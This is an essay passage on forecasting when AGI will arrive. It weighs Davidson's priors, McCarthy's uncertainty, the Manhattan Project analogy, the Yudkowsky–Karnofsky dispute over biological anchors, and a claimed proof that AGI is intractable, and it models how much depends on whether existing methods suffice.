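These are Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036, counting each year as one trial. He considered a start date of 2000 because computation comparable with the brain's became affordable around then, and 1650 because philosophers were starting to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols. For start dates between 1956 and 2000, the chance of success on the first trial affects the result far more than the start date does, and it has the least evidence of any input.

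Davidson's method also leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are getting closer, which he acknowledges is the most important evidence for some people. Events since 2021 show why this matters. In his cautious scenario for computation, the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million and take about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so nearly all the trials he had spread over sixteen years took place in the first five. None produced AGI, so his rule counts each as a failure and lowers the chance that the next will succeed. But the AI systems of 2025 could do far more than those of 2020, and most people who watched them improve would raise that chance.

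## When the needed knowledge is unknown

Davidson's imaginary forecaster knows nothing about what AI researchers still have to discover. John McCarthy, who was an AI researcher himself, didn't think he could forecast much better. In December 1972 he wrote notes to justify continued funding for his laboratory at Stanford from DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department. He wrote that the ultimate goal was programs with all the intellectual abilities of humans, and that nobody was close to it. Machines did much better than people at tasks that used only mental mechanisms researchers understood. In chess and mathematical proofs, those mechanisms helped but were not enough.

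He declined to give a date because "the main problems that have to be solved have not been fully identified". He was sure that AI needed at least one major stroke of genius. Human-level intelligence might follow within a few years of that, or many more discoveries might have to come first. He could say only that it would take "between five years and five hundred years".

That was a brave thing to write in a funding request. By Moravec's account, McCarthy had founded the laboratory in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Others had been just as hopeful. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, as predicting in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. McCarthy never doubted that people would eventually build a fully intelligent machine. More than thirty years after his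 notes, McCarthy (2004) pointed out that people had solved plenty of other difficult scientific problems.

The ends of McCarthy's range differ by a factor of a hundred, but a simple calculation gives a range nearly as wide. Suppose AGI needs one more idea, and each year there is a 3 per cent chance that somebody has it. There is then a 5 per cent chance that the idea arrives within 1.7 years and a 5 per cent chance that it takes more than 98. Those two times differ by a factor of 58, even though the calculation assumes we know exactly how many ideas are missing and how likely each year is to produce one, neither of which McCarthy knew.

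If AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, people can't predict when it will arrive from knowing when money or computation will be plentiful. Lenat predicted quite well how fast people could write rules for Cyc, but he couldn't infer from that whether rules would ever be enough.

### What physicists knew before they spent the money

People who think AGI needs only a big enough effort often cite the Manhattan Project, which started in 1942 and produced two kinds of atomic bomb in three years. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina reject the comparison, mainly because physicists had done the hard scientific work before the project began.

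The record supports them. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932 (Martin and Halina say 1930), and in December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus. Within months, physicists in several countries found that each split releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need.

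In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a sphere of uranium-235 would need a mass of about 600 grams to sustain a chain reaction. A bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms, roughly eighty times as much. But they knew what their answer depended on, such as how readily a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron reaches it, and other physicists could measure that. By 1941 a British committee had raised the estimate to about 11 kilograms. So when people understand a mechanism, they can calculate a requirement before building anything, and use experiments to correct the calculation even if it is badly wrong at first.

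As Martin and Halina explain, most of the project's $2 billion went to technical problems. Engineers had to separate uranium-235 from the far more common uranium-238, manufacture plutonium, and find a way to detonate it. Detonation was harder than anyone expected, because scientists at Los Alamos found in 1944 that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the simple design they had planned, and they had to develop a much more difficult one. Bain Capital Ventures' *The Most Valuable Takeaways for AI From the Manhattan Project*, an investor's essay, argues that several such problems could have delayed the project indefinitely and look manageable only in hindsight. That is fair for plutonium, but the simple design was so well understood for uranium that the army used it without testing it first.

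By 1941 physicists could make a reasonable attempt at estimating how much an atomic bomb would cost, but in 1934 nobody could have. The physicist Leo Szilard had realised in 1933 that an element that gives off two neutrons when it absorbs one could sustain a chain reaction, but he didn't know which element had this property. In December 1938, after years of failed experiments, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea, just as Hahn and Strassmann were finding the answer in Berlin. Even so, more money might well have helped Szilard, since there were only about ninety elements to try.

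Martin and Halina think AGI is more like the earlier situation. They argue that nobody understands the principles behind intelligence, so there is no list of well-defined engineering problems to spend the money on. People also don't agree on how they would recognise AGI, whereas everyone on the Manhattan Project knew it had worked after the first test explosion. Writing in 2019, Martin and Halina also doubted that AI would attract comparable funding. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, and they thought the world might invest that much in AI over several decades. The largest cloud companies now invest more than twenty times as much in one year. Their point about money is therefore out of date, but this makes their point about knowledge more important, because if only engineering remained, spending on this scale ought to finish the job fairly soon.

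Scaling laws predict fairly accurately how a model's loss falls with computation, so a defender of scaling can argue that AI now has something like Frisch and Peierls's calculation. But the physicists' theory also predicted what would happen once they had enough uranium, and nobody has a theory that predicts at what loss a model can do a scientist's job. AI researchers are better off than Szilard was, because they have a process that works and improves with more computation, but they don't know whether it leads to AGI.

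Once the knowledge exists, money seems to bring a technology forward by years, not decades. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries. When the knowledge is missing, money often achieves little. *Genius Breakthroughs and the Manhattan Project* lists later "new Manhattan Projects" that mostly failed, including the war on cancer, fusion power and AI itself, and concludes that the original was a fluke. But the Apollo programme succeeded, and its engineers also started from long-understood physics. These few cases fit Martin and Halina's explanation better than they fit luck.

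### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky used a similar point in 2021 to attack every forecast that starts from biology. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation it takes to build one with that knowledge. Only the first has a graph that anyone can extend.
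2. Different methods use computation differently. A chess program of 1988 searched through possible moves and needed very little training. In 2007, the best entry in a contest to predict film ratings combined 107 separate models, because nobody had a reliable way to get better results from one much larger model. Today's networks use enormous amounts of computation in training before they do anything useful.
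3. The computation that a brain or evolution used is therefore no guide to what an unknown method will need.
4. People can estimate the requirement only once they have a good idea of the method, and by then AGI is perhaps two years away.
5. Any date calculated earlier is close to worthless, even if the forecaster gives a wide range.

He illustrates the first step with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if everyone knew the law was true, they couldn't calculate the date of the disaster without knowing the current minimum.

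In the third step, Yudkowsky compares computation to electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks forecasting AGI from the brain's computation sounds more plausible only because we know less about how brains compute.

Karnofsky, who relied on Cotra's report, replied that electricity would also be a reasonable guide if AI got steadily better as it used more power, and if machines that used as much power as an insect were about as capable as one. He thought computation came much closer to meeting conditions like these.

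Evidence since then supports Karnofsky on computation, but only for one family of methods. Nobody knows whether the relation would hold for a new one. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* describes how large the change could be. Every piece of training data now involves all of a model's parameters, yet each piece adds only a little information, so a better method might not have to touch them all. If the work per piece stopped growing with the model, a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, would need ten times as much computation instead of a hundred, and the saving would grow with model size.

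Yudkowsky's own example was the mixture-of-experts design. He doubted it would lead anywhere, but thought something like it would eventually ruin Cotra's calculation. Many of the largest models now use it. Gundlach and colleagues found that it cuts the computation needed by about a factor of two, a gain small enough for a forecaster to include in an average rate of progress. The same has been true of other new methods so far, though that doesn't rule out a much larger gain.

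The fourth step is roughly right for the atomic bomb. Frisch and Peierls made their estimate five years before the first explosion, which is more than two years' warning but much less than the thirty years Cotra tried to cover.

### Bounds instead of dates

Karnofsky mainly replied that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption Cotra's report didn't make. Cotra calculated when one particular route to transformative AI would become affordable, and expected that by then somebody would have taken that route or found a cheaper one. New methods would only make transformative AI arrive earlier than she estimated. She still treated her date as a central estimate, because other obstacles could delay it.

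In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes a great deal. He thinks people will almost certainly not build transformative AI in the way the report describes, by training one huge model through blind trial and error on long tasks. He expects many narrower systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general. He also agrees that the report leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. What he takes from it is a set of limits on what one can reasonably believe:

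| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33–90% |

The argument for the later dates is that computation would by then be so plentiful that even very wasteful methods would be feasible, and researchers would have had forty or eighty years to solve the other problems. The limit for 2036 now looks least plausible. In 2021 Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by that year above 50 per cent, but several newer forecasts have medians around 2030. These bounds also depend on growth rates, and Cotra's rate for algorithms was much too low.

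Yudkowsky answered that a computation-heavy method sets a bound only if it would work. He suspected that GPT models enlarged to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of 2021 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which didn't yet exist. Karnofsky thought that something not very different from those models would probably be enough, given far more computation and decades of further ideas. That leaves a much smaller disagreement than the one they started with, about how likely it is that a known method, or a close relative of one, can produce AGI at all.

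They also argued about Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that AI forecasts always give a date thirty years away. Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's 2050 was exactly thirty years after 2020. Karnofsky replied that his median was forty years away and that others who used the same report arrived at fifteen years or less. The coincidence is a reason to check how Cotra chose her inputs, but it can't show which input was wrong.

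### When ignorance makes a forecast too late

Being unsure when AGI will arrive is a good reason to give a wide range of dates, but it doesn't show where the median should be. Yudkowsky invents a character called Humbali who argues that anyone unsure of an early forecast should spread the probability over more years, which moves the median later. Yudkowsky asks him about a forecaster who spreads the probability extremely widely, with a median 50,000 years away. That forecast gives only about a 1 per cent chance of AGI in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident.

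Yudkowsky argues that forecasts from existing methods tend to be too late because knowledge accumulates, so the most efficient known way of building AGI can only become more efficient. In 1960, he suggests, the most efficient method anyone could have described was to rerun evolution on a computer, which would take about 10^43 operations. Stochastic gradient descent, today's standard training method, lowered that figure by about ten orders of magnitude. A forecaster who had calculated a date from the 1960 figure would have predicted AGI too late.

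If an estimate is predictably too high, it is an informative upper bound. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that we can learn almost nothing from such calculations. One of his characters raises this objection, and Yudkowsky admits that it has some merit. His revised position is that the biological estimates provide very little information about the date, and that he has separate reasons for thinking Cotra's dates are too late.

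Experts have sometimes been surprised by how soon something happened. Wilbur Wright admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903, in an aeroplane they had built themselves. But people remember such stories because they are surprising, and Szilard's contemporaries who expected nothing from nuclear energy in 1934 were right for several years.

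Some people accept everything Yudkowsky says about new methods and conclude that AGI will arrive later than the computation it needs, because the new method might take a long time to find. Who is right depends on whether existing methods would work without the new one.

### How the date depends on one probability

Suppose the computation for AGI becomes available in year 8. With probability p, existing methods are enough, and AGI arrives that year. Otherwise it needs one missing idea, which again has a 3 per cent chance of turning up in each year from now on. AGI then arrives in year 8 or in the year of the discovery, whichever is later. If p is 0.4, the chance of AGI by year 8 is

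0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.97^8) ≈ 53 per cent

so the median is year 8. If p is 0.2, the chance is only 37 per cent, and the median is year 16.

| Probability that existing methods suffice | AGI by year 8 | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84% | year 8 | year 23 |
| 0.4 | 53% | year 8 | year 59 |
| 0.2 | 37% | year 16 | year 69 |
| 0 | 22% | year 23 | year 76 |

Any p above about 0.36 gives a median of year 8, so two forecasters who put p at 0.4 and 0.8 would give the same median date. A reader would need the rest of their forecasts to see how much they disagree.

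A better estimate of the requirement doesn't help much if p is low. At the recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, a requirement 140,000 times smaller would make the computation available in year 3 instead of year 8, but with p at 0.2 the median would still be year 16. The yearly chance of finding the missing idea matters far more. The median is year 8 if that chance is 6 per cent and year 47 if it is 1 per cent. Davidson's rate for mathematical conjectures, 1 in 170 a year, would give year 80. A missing idea in AI may be much easier to find than a proof of a famous conjecture, especially with so many people looking and with AI to help them, but nobody knows how much easier.

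The example also shows how abruptly a sensible forecast can change. Someone who puts p at 0.4 expects AGI in year 8. If that year ends without it, she knows that existing methods aren't enough, and her median moves back 23 years, to year 31. Real forecasters don't know the requirement this precisely, so their dates would slip more gradually. They might also keep saying for years that slightly more computation was needed.

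People have to estimate p from arguments about what the methods can do, or by observing how much progress they make, because p can't be calculated from the number of chips or dollars.

### A claimed proof that no budget is enough

The most sweeping of these arguments would make p zero for any method that learns from data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the computation it takes grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases. If they are right, no budget would be enough to build AGI by this route, and anything companies produce in the near future is at best a decoy.

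They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions. She gets as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it, and has to find a program of limited length that does at least somewhat better than guessing in new situations. They compare her task with a puzzle that computer scientists already consider intractable. The solver of the puzzle gets a set of examples and a promise that either some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and has to say which is true. If the engineer had a fast method, she could solve the puzzle by running that method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat the coin. They conclude that she can't have a fast method.

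Guerzhoy (2024) identified the gap in the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The puzzle's examples can follow almost any pattern, but the engineer's examples come from people, whose behaviour is highly structured. A person playing chess nearly always makes legal moves. A method could learn human behaviour quickly and still fail on the strange patterns that make the puzzle hard, such as the output of a secret code. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

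Guerzhoy also points out that the proof doesn't use any facts about people. If human behaviour were replaced with the labels of ImageNet's pictures, the same proof would imply that no computer can learn to recognise the pictures, though AlexNet did. It would even imply that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The journal that published the original claim has since published this rebuttal. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, had summarised the theorem more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Whether the theorem applies in practice depends on those assumptions, because engineers choose designs that suit the data they expect.

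Guerzhoy argues that people can't carry out many of the procedures that generate unlearnable patterns entirely in their heads. They use pen and paper, and learning becomes easier if the examples include their working. This answers a possible defence of the proof, that people can carry out any procedure, including these. He says he hasn't proved the opposite and that human behaviour may still turn out to be intractable to learn. Even then, AGI as defined here only has to do people's work, which it could do without predicting what a person would do.

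The human brain is a problem for any proof of this kind. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if no physical process can produce human-level language in a feasible amount of computation, evolution must have had astronomical luck. Evolution could have been that lucky, as Shulman and Bostrom explain, but few people who call AGI intractable seem to have this in mind.

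*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which defends an earlier book, goes further and argues that AGI is impossible by any method, because mathematics can't adequately model the systems one would have to model to build it. If so, McCarthy's missing discoveries don't exist. But a model that is inadequate as a description can still be good enough for a job. For example, language models began to win Turing's game although nobody had an adequate mathematical theory of conversation.

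Most sceptics claim less than this. Guerzhoy sorted well-known objections to language models by whether the task is supposed to be impossible to compute, too slow to compute, impossible for such a network to represent, or impossible for it to learn from a realistic amount of data. A surprising number were about learning. These objections are partly claims about the requirement, because sceptics who raise them accept that a large enough network could do the work but argue that present methods would need more examples than anyone can supply.

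### How far existing methods have gone

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that human-level intelligence needs a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict the consequences of its actions, and that language models don't have one. Guerzhoy interprets this as doubt about whether a network can learn a world model from text, since a sufficiently large network could represent one. In 2026, LeCun still held that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence.

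Some of the sceptics' more specific expectations have proved wrong. *Don't expect AGI anytime soon* reports that LeCun admitted in a debate that the deep-learning models of the time couldn't write long, complex Python programs, because that requires planning. It treats this as evidence that deep learning needs a symbolic component, meaning explicit rules and symbols like those used in logic. AI systems now routinely write long programs, and METR's time horizon has grown from minutes to at least 16 hours in three years.

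Yudkowsky's guess that scaling would stall near GPT-4 is harder to judge. Strictly speaking, it remains untested, because nobody has trained a brain-sized network with the exact methods of 2021. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o without reasoning training, but the biggest gains came with reasoning training. If that counts as a new idea, the sceptics were right that one was missing, and it arrived within about three years of Yudkowsky's essay. Otherwise, the existing methods have gone much further than he expected.

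The same ambiguity affects p. Today's programming systems also run their code, read the error messages and try again, and a sceptic could call the software they use for this a symbolic component. A forecaster who gives a 40 per cent chance that "existing methods" will suffice should therefore say which changes she would still count as existing methods, because otherwise she can claim to have been right whatever happens.

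How much the recent progress should raise p depends on how far one would expect an inadequate method to get. Suppose someone in 2020 put p at 0.2. If existing methods can produce AGI, they were bound to master long programming tasks on the way. If they can't, let q be the chance that they would have got this far anyway. After seeing them succeed, she should raise p to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × q)

With q at 0.25, p rises to 0.5, and the median in the earlier example moves from year 16 to year 8. With q at 0.8, p rises only to 0.24. LeCun could reasonably choose a high q, because programming suits current AI methods unusually well. Programmers have published vast amounts of code that models can learn from, and a computer can often check immediately whether a program works. Someone who thought in 2020 that all long tasks needed the same missing ability should choose a low q.

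Success at long tasks with neither advantage, such as running a research project whose results take months to judge, would be stronger evidence that existing methods suffice. If AI keeps improving at programming but stalls on such tasks, LeCun's view will look much more plausible. METR has measured mostly software tasks, so its results can't yet show which of these is happening.
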